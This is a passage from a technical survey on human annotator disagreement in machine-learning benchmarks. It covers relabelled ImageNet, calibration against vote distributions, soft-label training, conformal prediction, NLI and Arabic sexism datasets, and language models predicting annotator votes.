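In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) extended the work to all 50,000 images. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed no ImageNet class. The table gives the accuracy of five of their ten models on the images with at least one valid label. The last column covers 2,763 images that have only one correct label and were originally labeled wrong.

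| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The multimodal models gained the most but remained well behind. EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth, behind two models trained to match pictures with text. The top two and bottom three models kept their places.

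The last column reverses the overall order. The reversal is partly a result of arithmetic, as with the ImageNet corrections of Northcutt and colleagues, but it also suggests that classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned some of its labelling mistakes.

The new labels also depend on the annotators' instructions. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels on 33.3% of the images, compared with 14.9% in the labels of Beyer and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues had first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked for tiny ones, so they limited the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Longer lists of accepted labels also make the test easier, so scores against them are not directly comparable with older scores.

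Another difficulty is that models helped to make the labels. Annotators saw suggestions from image models and, in a later round of checks, from multimodal ones. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4o's answers on disputed images, the annotators adopted those answers or added them to their own labels about half the time. This helped to catch objects that people had missed, but it may also have moved the labels towards the answers that such models tend to give. Volkov and colleagues conclude, mainly from their experience of the project, that language models now label these images better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better still. However, labels made with a model's help are not a fully independent test of whether models have surpassed people.

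## Measuring a model's confidence against human votes

If only 60% of people call an image a cat, a model that answers "cat" with 99% confidence overstates how many of them would agree. The usual calibration test rewards such confidence because it compares the model's answers with majority labels.

### How researchers measure calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. If the model is well calibrated, answers with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into groups, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each group with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

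$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, out of $n$ in total. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. On 600 of them its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 88%, and on the other 400 the figures are 70% and 68%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.05.

An answer usually counts as correct if it matches the majority or published label. Suppose human votes split 60/40 on each of 100 items, and two models always choose the majority label. The table compares the models' confidence with both the majority labels and the human votes.

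| Model's confidence | Matches majority label | Gap | Matches a random vote | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 60% | 0 |

Majority labels make the first model look perfectly calibrated and the second badly underconfident, even though the second model's probabilities match the human votes exactly. When both are scored against the votes instead, the second model is perfectly calibrated and the first is overconfident.

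### Comparing confidence item by item

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that a model count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts every item's vote distribution exactly. ECE against majority labels does not meet this requirement. The top prediction of a model that matches the votes exactly is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only the top vote share. Its ECE is therefore one minus the average top vote share, which equals the Bayes error estimated from the votes.

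They showed this on part of ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The predictor that matched the human votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa had a better ECE, 0.14, even though it matched the majority label on only 74% of the items.

They propose three measures that compare a model with the votes on each item:

- The distribution error is the total variation between the model's probabilities and the vote shares.
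- The entropy error is the model's entropy minus the entropy of the votes. A negative value means that the model is more certain than the annotators are as a group.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do.

Computing ECE against randomly drawn votes would also satisfy their requirement, but it is a weaker test. The table shows this for the earlier ten-item test set, which has five unanimous items and five split 60/40. All three models predict the majority label for every item.

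| Model's confidence | ECE, majority labels | ECE, votes | Average distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every item | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% on every item | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% on unanimous items, 60% on split ones | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The second model's confidence does not show which items divide people. Its ECE against votes is still zero because its 80% confidence matches the average vote share. Only the distribution error distinguishes it from the third model.

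Baan and colleagues also examined *temperature scaling*, the standard way to repair a model's calibration. It divides a network's scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before they are turned into probabilities. With two labels and $T = 2$, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, because odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

They chose the temperature that gave RoBERTa the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, which favours the method. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but the model also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer items. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. Little of the improvement in ECE came from recognising which items people dispute.

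For comparison, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used them to predict the distribution of all 100. The errors were far smaller than those of either version of RoBERTa. This comparison slightly favors the human sample, since the 20 votes are among the 100 they are scored against, but that overlap could not explain such a large difference.

The item-level measures need many votes per item. Baan and colleagues describe the distribution error as a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This holds if the vote distribution is known exactly but can fail when items have few votes, as in the earlier example with total variation. The problem is minor with 100 votes per item, but most datasets have far fewer.

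### Adjusting confidence with votes

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a study from March 2026, keeps ECE but changes the labels. It draws one vote from each item's vote distribution, computes ECE against these votes, and averages the result over 100 draws.

The study reports errors against both majority labels and sampled labels only for simulated data, in which one of three clusters of points had labels split 70/30. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error against sampled labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling made the model more confident, including on the points where 30% of labels differed from the majority.

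The researchers took real votes from CIFAR-10H and from 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. The image models were ResNet-50 (97.3% accuracy) and a Vision Transformer (98.1%). The language models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a similar network. Besides temperature scaling, the researchers tried Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that adjusts each label's score using the scores of all the others. They fitted each adjustment on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The table gives ECE against votes, in percent.

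| Adjustment | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, one vote per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Dirichlet, all votes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
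| Temperature, softened majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

The choice of labels mattered much more than the choice of method. With majority labels, the flexible method did worse than the simple one on all four models. If 70% of annotators chose a label, fitting to the majority label pushes the model's confidence in it towards 100%, while fitting to the votes pushes it towards 70%. For ResNet-50, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with votes. After adjustment with majority labels, an image model's confidence typically differed from the vote share by about 2 percentage points on nearly unanimous images and about 18 on the most disputed ones.

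Temperature scaling worked as well with one vote per item as with fifty or a hundred, because it estimates a single number from thousands of items by minimising cross-entropy, which is an average over votes. About 250 images were enough to adjust the CIFAR-10 models. Correcting a model's overall confidence therefore takes fewer votes than checking its confidence on each item.

The last row of the table is surprising because that method uses no minority votes. It calculates the average probability the model assigns to labels other than the majority label, then softens every majority label by that amount. The result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who proved that annotator disagreement cannot be determined from majority labels alone, because the method works when the model's average happens to be close to the average share of annotators who disagree with the majority. On one set of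 skin images, with simulated doctors' votes, it reduced one model's error only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

Calibrating a model to human votes usually worsens its calibration to majority labels. The researchers think this rarely matters, because the two standards agree when labels are unambiguous. That argument fits CIFAR-10 poorly, because an image can have a reliable published label and still divide people who see only the small version. For such images, the confidence of a model calibrated to the votes will be lower than the rate at which it matches the published labels.

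### Learning uncertainty from people or from models

Temperature scaling applies one correction to every item, so it can't teach a model which items are disputed, but training on votes might. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on features from fixed, pretrained networks, using either soft labels or majority labels. They measured the *KL divergence*, which is cross-entropy against the votes minus the entropy of the votes. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the vote distribution.

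On 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover all levels of disagreement, training on soft labels reduced the divergence from 0.60 to 0.41, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose from 0.35 to 0.49. On ChaosNLI, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, so even the better classifier's entropy still poorly predicted which sentence pairs divide people.

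New votes can also correct an item's label, and some of the benefit that researchers attribute to soft labels could come from these corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separated the effect of corrections from the effect of soft labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (May 2026). They collected new labels for about 3,000 handwritten MNIST digits and about 2,500 artificial ones. A neural network had made the artificial digits by blending pairs of digits, and another model had supplied their soft labels.

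About six of the 480 annotators judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes" in the main version of the soft labels. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the artificial ones. The researchers deliberately included many hard digits, so the 3% is not an estimate for MNIST as a whole.

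They then trained three small networks on each kind of label. The table gives results for LeNet, an early convolutional network, on test images where the annotators disagreed. Accuracy is measured against the new majority labels, and divergence is measured from the new soft labels.

| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST divergence | Artificial digits accuracy | Artificial digits divergence |
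|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| New soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On MNIST, correcting the labels did not improve accuracy, and all of the gain came from the soft labels. On the artificial digits, corrections and soft labels each added about 4 points. Soft labels gave the lowest divergence on both sets.

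The artificial digits originally had soft labels that reflected a model's uncertainty. Models trained on them matched human judgements less closely than models trained on single labels from people. Collins and colleagues had found that even uniform soft labels improved calibration about as much as votes did. The two results are compatible because any softening can reduce overconfidence, while matching people's uncertainty on particular images requires information about those images.

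Pavlovic and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence late in training with the share of annotators who had been unsure about each image. For one network on the artificial digits, the correlation was −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with model-made labels. This is weaker evidence than the test results, because a network trained on human soft labels has already been fitted to much the same information. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and digits are a narrow test.

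Research on language models suggests a similar gap. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports earlier findings that the spread of labels from language models only partly matches human disagreement and varies between models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction for emotions in text.

### Conformal prediction

A model can also express uncertainty by giving several possible labels. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version works as follows:

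1. Take 99 items with known labels that the model did not train on, and record the probability it gives to the correct label of each.
2. Sort these probabilities and use the tenth lowest as a threshold.
3. For a new item, output every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

If the new item comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

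The guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to set the threshold. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on every item and the model's probabilities match that split exactly. With majority labels, all 99 recorded probabilities are 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 and every set contains only the majority label. These sets contain a random annotator's label only 60% of the time, below the promised 90%.

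Stutz and colleagues fix this by drawing labels from the vote distribution in the first step. In the example, about 40 of the 99 recorded probabilities are then 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.4, and each set contains both labels. Drawing several labels per item makes the result depend less on chance, but repeated items break the assumption behind the simple proof. The guarantee then falls to 80% for a target of 90%, although the rate in their experiments stayed close to the target. A variant that sets aside some items for a further correction restores almost the full guarantee.

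The researchers tested the method on photographs from 1,949 cases of skin conditions, with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible, and the researchers turned the rankings into a weight for each condition. The target coverage was 73%, but when the researchers chose the threshold using only the top-weighted condition of each case, the sets covered 62% of the experts' weight on average. One set left out melanoma, a dangerous cancer that experts had listed.

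Sampling from the weights raised coverage to the target, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The larger sets would give a doctor more possibilities to rule out, but the smaller ones looked more precise only because they left out much of the experts' disagreement.

Even with sampled labels, the guarantee holds only on average across items. If half the items are unanimous and half split 60/40, a model can meet a 75% target by giving only the most common label for each item. Its sets cover all the votes on the unanimous items and 60% on the others, for an average of 80%. The sets are still too small for the disputed items, where a user most needs the extra labels. For skin conditions, the guarantee concerns what dermatologists would say, which may differ from what the patient has.

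### Should a model be as uncertain as the crowd?

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers interpret a model's probability in two ways. Some read 60% as the chance that the model's answer is right, and others as a forecast that 60% of people would give that answer. If a model divides its probability evenly between two labels, a user cannot tell whether people are evenly divided or the model is uncertain.

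Singh and colleagues argue that a model's confidence should match the crowd's uncertainty. They regard the vote distribution as the truth about an item when annotators have good reasons to disagree, so a model that reports 100% confidence on an item with a 60/40 vote split is wrong about it. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where there may be no fact beyond how people respond, but less persuasive for their own CIFAR-10H images, each of which shows a particular animal or vehicle.

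The opposing view is that users need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and human disagreement can be a poor guide to that. A model may correctly recognise a blurred deer that most people call a dog, in which case copying their votes would understate how likely it is to be right. It may also fail on an unusual picture that everyone recognises, and a forecast of unanimous votes would then be dangerously overconfident. The votes also depend on who was asked, and some of the disagreement comes from carelessness. If a task's instructions are meant to settle every case, disagreement indicates mistakes that a model shouldn't imitate.

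The 2024 paper recommends measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The model's probabilities would forecast the votes, and a second estimate, perhaps from another model trained to predict errors, would show how far to trust that forecast. A moderation system could then report that about 60% of people would find a comment offensive, and also that it was trained on few similar comments. The second estimate is hard to test because there is no direct record of how uncertain the model should have been.

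A system that reports only one confidence score should be calibrated against the labels that fit its intended use. For CIFAR-10, as with accuracy, those are the corrected published labels if the system is meant to identify what was photographed, and the CIFAR-10H votes if it is meant to predict what people will see in the small image.

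## Disagreement in language and moderation benchmarks

Annotators can read every word of a text and still disagree about what it implies or whether it is offensive. A clearer copy usually can't resolve these disagreements, as it often can when annotators disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog. Many of these texts also lack outside evidence for checking the majority label, such as the search term used to find a CIFAR-10 image.

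### Sentence pairs that divide careful readers

Natural language inference, the sentence-pair task used in *VariErr NLI*, provides clear examples of disagreement. In one pair from SNLI, a large dataset built on photo captions, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the second sentence is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 people, 50 answered that the second sentence follows from the premise (entailment) and 50 that it neither follows nor conflicts (neutral). Someone who pictures an ordinary parachute descent will accept it, while someone else may object that the person isn't falling or was never in danger. SNLI labels the pair "entailment" because three of the five original annotators chose that.

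This pair would be labeled "neutral" under the stricter definition used in formal logic, where a sentence follows only if it is true in every situation where the premise is true, because a person can glide without falling to safety. Most benchmark makers have instead asked what a typical reader would infer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts an early argument about this choice. Zaenen and co-authors wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge annotators could use. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because the aim is to model the inferences they make in practice, and most later datasets followed his approach.

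Annotators who applied strict logic would still disagree on some pairs, because strict logic requires fixed word meanings and people understand some words differently. In one pair that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

To test whether such splits are just noise, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. After they removed unreliable annotators and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, averaging 39 ratings each. If everyone shares one answer and strays from it at random, the ratings should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If people hold two readings, a curve with two humps should fit better. They fitted both curves to part of each pair's ratings and tested them on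 ten ratings they had held back.

Most pairs had a single cluster of ratings, but about 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Allowing for extra clusters generally improved predictions of the held-out ratings, so the splits reappeared with other annotators and did not average out as more ratings were collected. The 20% figure is rough because ratings near the end of a slider can be skewed even when people agree, and a second cluster may partly reflect that skew.

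Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether missing context causes disagreement and found that annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. They replaced one word in sentences from Wikipedia and asked whether the new version followed from the old one. Annotators saw only the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph and the new sentence. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 with words, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. For example, annotators who saw only the words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal disagreed.

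Longer texts are more tiring to judge, and fatigue alone could scatter the ratings. The researchers also call this part of their study exploratory. A better measure is how much a second cluster improves the fit, because tired annotators would probably not form clusters. The improvement rose from 0.11 with words to 0.21 with sentences, then barely changed with paragraphs, at 0.22. Extra context did not remove the splits, but the evidence that it keeps adding to them is weak.

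### A hundred votes per pair

The 100 votes on the parachute pair come from ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They selected pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI for which only three of the five original annotators chose the published label. To keep out careless workers, they required a qualifying test, which about 40% of candidates failed, and included items with known answers among the tasks.

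The majority of the 100 votes differed from the published label on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI pairs and 32% of the 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. Some of the reversals were large. According to the published label for one pair, a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of 100 people chose "neutral" in the new vote.

Change rates this high can occur even when the original annotators were careful. Suppose 70% of people would choose one label for a pair and 30% would choose another. If five votes on that pair split three to two, the less popular label has a 30% chance of being the one with three votes. Choosing only pairs with three-to-two votes therefore leads to many reversals. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one, although new votes on the other pairs would probably have added a few more.

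Nie and colleagues also collected votes on all 1,532 development items of a third dataset, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. The new majority label differed from the single original label on 10.6% of the items.

Nie and colleagues then tested nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy was about 90% on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Since most of the models' errors were on disputed items, they ask whether further gains there would mean anything. Their doubt is justified for items where two labels are nearly tied, because picking one of the two at random matches the majority about half the time.

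The models of 2020 still had room to improve. When a second group of 100 people voted on 200 of the MultiNLI pairs, their majority label matched the first group's on 86% of them. The best model matched the first group's majority on only 64% of the full set. None of the nine models gave probabilities closer to the votes on the MultiNLI pairs than an even split across the three labels.

### From a caption to a photograph

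Because SNLI's premises are photo captions, researchers can replace the caption with the photograph and ask the same question. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 225 pairs with the published label "neutral". The same five people judged each sentence first against the caption and later against the photograph. Each time they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

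With the photograph, average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54, a difference small enough to be chance. Entropy fell on 63 pairs, rose on 85 and stayed the same on 77. These counts are rough because, with five votes per pair, one changed vote can move a pair from one group to another. A photograph can answer a question that the caption left open, but it can also show details that people interpret differently.

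The annotators' average confidence was about 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two, for both captions and photographs, so they were not simply guessing on the disputed pairs. Their labels also did not capture some of the variation in their reasoning. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, and in 157 of them the annotator had kept the same label for a different reason.

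The researchers gave the same items to 13 models that accept both text and images. Accuracy against the majority label was 70–91% with captions and 45–62% with photographs. Accuracy fell partly because the right answers changed, since "neutral" was the majority label for most captions but for far fewer photographs. But accuracy also fell by 12 to 42 percentage points on the pairs where "neutral" was still the majority label for the photograph.

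Accuracy was lower on disputed pairs, but the gap between captions and photographs remained at every level of agreement, so human disagreement explains only some of the errors. The models were especially poor at recognising that a photograph contradicted a sentence, and even the best did so in only 42% of cases. All 13 models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

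### Sexism and intolerance

Judgements of offence depend on a comment's meaning and on the reader's threshold for offence. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not, following a written definition with examples. The annotators averaged 98.3% accuracy on hidden check items with clear answers, but split two to one on 34.1% of the comments.

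Accidental slips cannot explain most of these splits. When annotators saw a comment again in a later session, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. If every change came from a slip in one of the two sessions, about 3.4% of votes were slips, which would split only about 10% of the comments. This estimate is rough because only 96 comments appeared twice and annotators may have remembered some of them. A likelier cause is that annotators had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%, while the three Egyptian annotators' rates were within four percentage points of one another.

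Bazaid and Zubiaga compared these votes with the errors of GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and of two smaller Arabic language models they had trained on the majority labels. All three models missed the majority label far more often on disputed comments (30–45%) than on unanimous ones (9–23%). On each disputed comment, one of the three annotators dissented, so an annotator chosen at random would miss the majority label 33% of the time. The models' error rates on these comments are therefore not much worse than a person's. Their errors on unanimous comments are more serious, because all three annotators agreed on those labels.

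GPT-5.6 also wrongly flagged more comments than the smaller models did, but it missed fewer sexist ones. On the combined test set, it flagged 18–23% of the comments that no annotator had called sexist, compared with 12–14% for the smaller models. It missed only about 7% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 20–22% for the smaller models. Their overall Macro-F1 scores, which average performance on the two classes, were close, at 0.80 for GPT-5.6 and 0.77 for the better of the smaller models.

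GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged as sexist 89 comments that both smaller models got right. Of these, 35 gave women religious advice or told them to dress modestly, for example by calling the hijab an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared agreement by question instead of by item. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. They largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, the state holding the election. They agreed much less on whether it was intolerant, whether it was meant to amuse and whether it encouraged reflection.

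The table gives the F1 score against the majority label for the agreed questions (higher is better) and the Brier score for the disputed ones (lower is better). The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the model's mean answer over five runs and the share of annotators who said yes. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Amusing (Brier) | Reflective (Brier) |
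|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often fall behind medium-sized ones where people disagree. Intolerance is the only question where this clearly holds in both model families. The largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions. A model that always answered 50% would score no worse than 0.25, and only the largest Qwen model beat 0.25 on either of those two questions, doing so on one. The main weakness on these two questions is therefore that almost no model of any size predicted the votes well.

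Dividing by question also means the disputed group includes posts that everyone found intolerant, so the results don't show how the models do on just the posts that divided people.

### Valid perspectives, fixed rules and mistakes

Researchers who call themselves perspectivists want benchmarks to keep dissenting votes because they regard many of them as valid readings. Barbara Plank calls such disagreement "human label variation" to avoid treating it as error from the start. Valerio Basile and co-authors argued in 2021 that evaluation should take disagreement into account and not rely on one correct label. In a paper with Leonardelli and other colleagues, Plank and Basile call it untenable to reconcile people's different interpretations on many subjective tasks. The approach also has a political motive. The organisers of NLPerspectives (2025), a workshop on perspectivism, want more voices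 represented in datasets and evaluation.

The usual reply is that some tasks have one right answer because someone has set a rule. A platform that removes sexist comments has to apply one policy to everybody. If that policy allows religious advice about dress, an annotator who labels such advice as sexist has misapplied it, even if the label is sincere. Scoring a moderation system against annotators' personal views would then measure its agreement with those views rather than how well it applies the policy.

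However, annotators can still disagree on cases that a rule does not cover. The Arabic annotators had a definition, eight types of sexism and five types of comment that mention women without being sexist, and they still split on a third of the comments. More detailed guidelines would probably have reduced that share, but they would not have changed what readers in each country find sexist, which Bazaid and Zubiaga wanted to capture. Whether a comment fits a definition and whether a reader finds it sexist are different questions. When annotators must use their own judgement at the edges of a definition, a dissenting annotator could be answering either one.

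Some dissenting labels are mistakes, and keeping every vote as a valid perspective would preserve them. In *VariErr NLI*, annotators withdrew 15% of their own labels on a second look. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports disagreement on a task about unstated actions, such as the act of reading implied by "she began the book". It attributes the disagreement to annotators' difficulty in imagining a different scenario and argues that only one label is typically correct.

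The perspectivist case is strongest when the task is defined by what people think. If "follows from" means what a typical reader would infer, the 50–50 vote on the parachute pair is the best available answer, and neither label should count as wrong. The case is weaker when annotators apply a written policy, because the minority may have noticed something the majority missed or may have skipped a paragraph of the rules. Only the annotators' reasons can show which happened, and most datasets don't record them.

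### Can language models supply the missing votes?

Most benchmarks have too few votes to show how people disagree, and language models might estimate the missing votes cheaply. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful, find a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to the DeepSeek-R1 family, which was trained to reason using problems with checkable answers. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters.

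The reasoning-trained models estimated the split of human votes less accurately than ordinary models on the most disputed items. Where the minority had between a third and half of the votes, their estimates were closer than those of ordinary models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons, compared with 62% on randomly chosen items. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates on the disputed items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

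Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's output focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the first approach, though Ni and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

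Neither kind of model was good at recognising disputed items. Averaged over model sizes, their estimates on these items were off by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. A constant estimate of 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. The models weren't told that all these items were disputed, but errors this large mean that they often predicted much more agreement than there was.

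Much smaller models trained on human votes usually did better. One of them, ModernBERT, was off by 9 to 15 points on four of the five sets of disputed items, and by 25 on the hate-speech set. Its training required thousands of items with several votes each, which most benchmarks lack. The human vote shares were also imprecise, since an item could have as few as four votes.

Newer models have improved on part of this. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 how many of the three annotators had called a comment sexist, its answers were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 37 for a baseline that gave every comment the same typical share. It was also more accurate than the smaller models trained on the votes. But it could hardly tell which comments were disputed. It scored 0.60 at ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple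 model based on word frequencies did at least as well.

LeWiDi-2025, the latest Learning with Disagreements competition, tested systems that could learn from human votes. Fifteen teams entered, and some predicted both the vote distribution and each annotator's label. The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The figures are error rates for irony and inference, and average error as a share of the scale for the two rating tasks.

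| Task | Annotators | Best system | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Inference (VariErr NLI) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Systems predicted individual annotators' labels well when the same four people had labelled every item. On the irony dataset, which had hundreds of annotators, the best system hardly improved on the simple baseline. The leading systems on the two small datasets also used the annotators' written explanations, which few benchmarks include.

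On irony, the winner's predicted vote distributions had an average Manhattan distance of 0.42 from the actual ones, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution. Most replies had only about five votes. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 30% would still have an average distance of 0.35 from five sampled votes. Much of the winner's error may therefore come from the small number of votes.

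*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement and then on the competition's own data. To predict an annotator's label, the model used as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its results, while the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. The top three teams all predicted each annotator's label separately and combined the predictions into a vote distribution. The second-place team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method gave competitive distributions even without training the model on the task.

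Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data. Such systems could therefore help a benchmark's makers predict how people who have labelled part of the benchmark would label the rest. The competition did not test whether the systems can predict the votes of annotators who were not in the training data, which they would have to do for a benchmark that kept only its majority labels.
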